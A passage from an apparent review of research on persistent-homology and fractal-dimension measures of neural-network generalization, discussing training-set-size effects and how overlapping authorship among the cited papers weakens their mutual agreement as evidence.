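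Training set size poses a similar problem. Apart from the Langevin experiment, the rankings here use a fixed amount of data. Tuci and colleagues found that lifetime sums can grow with the training set, even though the generalization gap usually shrinks.

### Overlapping authors

Many of these results come from the same group of researchers. Umut Şimşekli co-wrote the original heavy-tail paper, both early studies of the PH dimension, the study by Andreeva and colleagues, *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* and the diffusion-model paper. Tolga Birdal and Benjamin Dupuis each co-wrote several of these papers. Agreement between the papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

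The overlap in authorship affects the negative results too. In two later papers, researchers who helped develop the PH dimension reported that it failed on transformers and on a small MNIST network, which makes those failures more credible. But in both papers they also introduced new measures and found that these did better overall. The first introduced the lifetime sum and positive magnitude, and the second introduced the sharpness dimension. Tan and colleagues are not part of this group, but they tested only the PH dimension.
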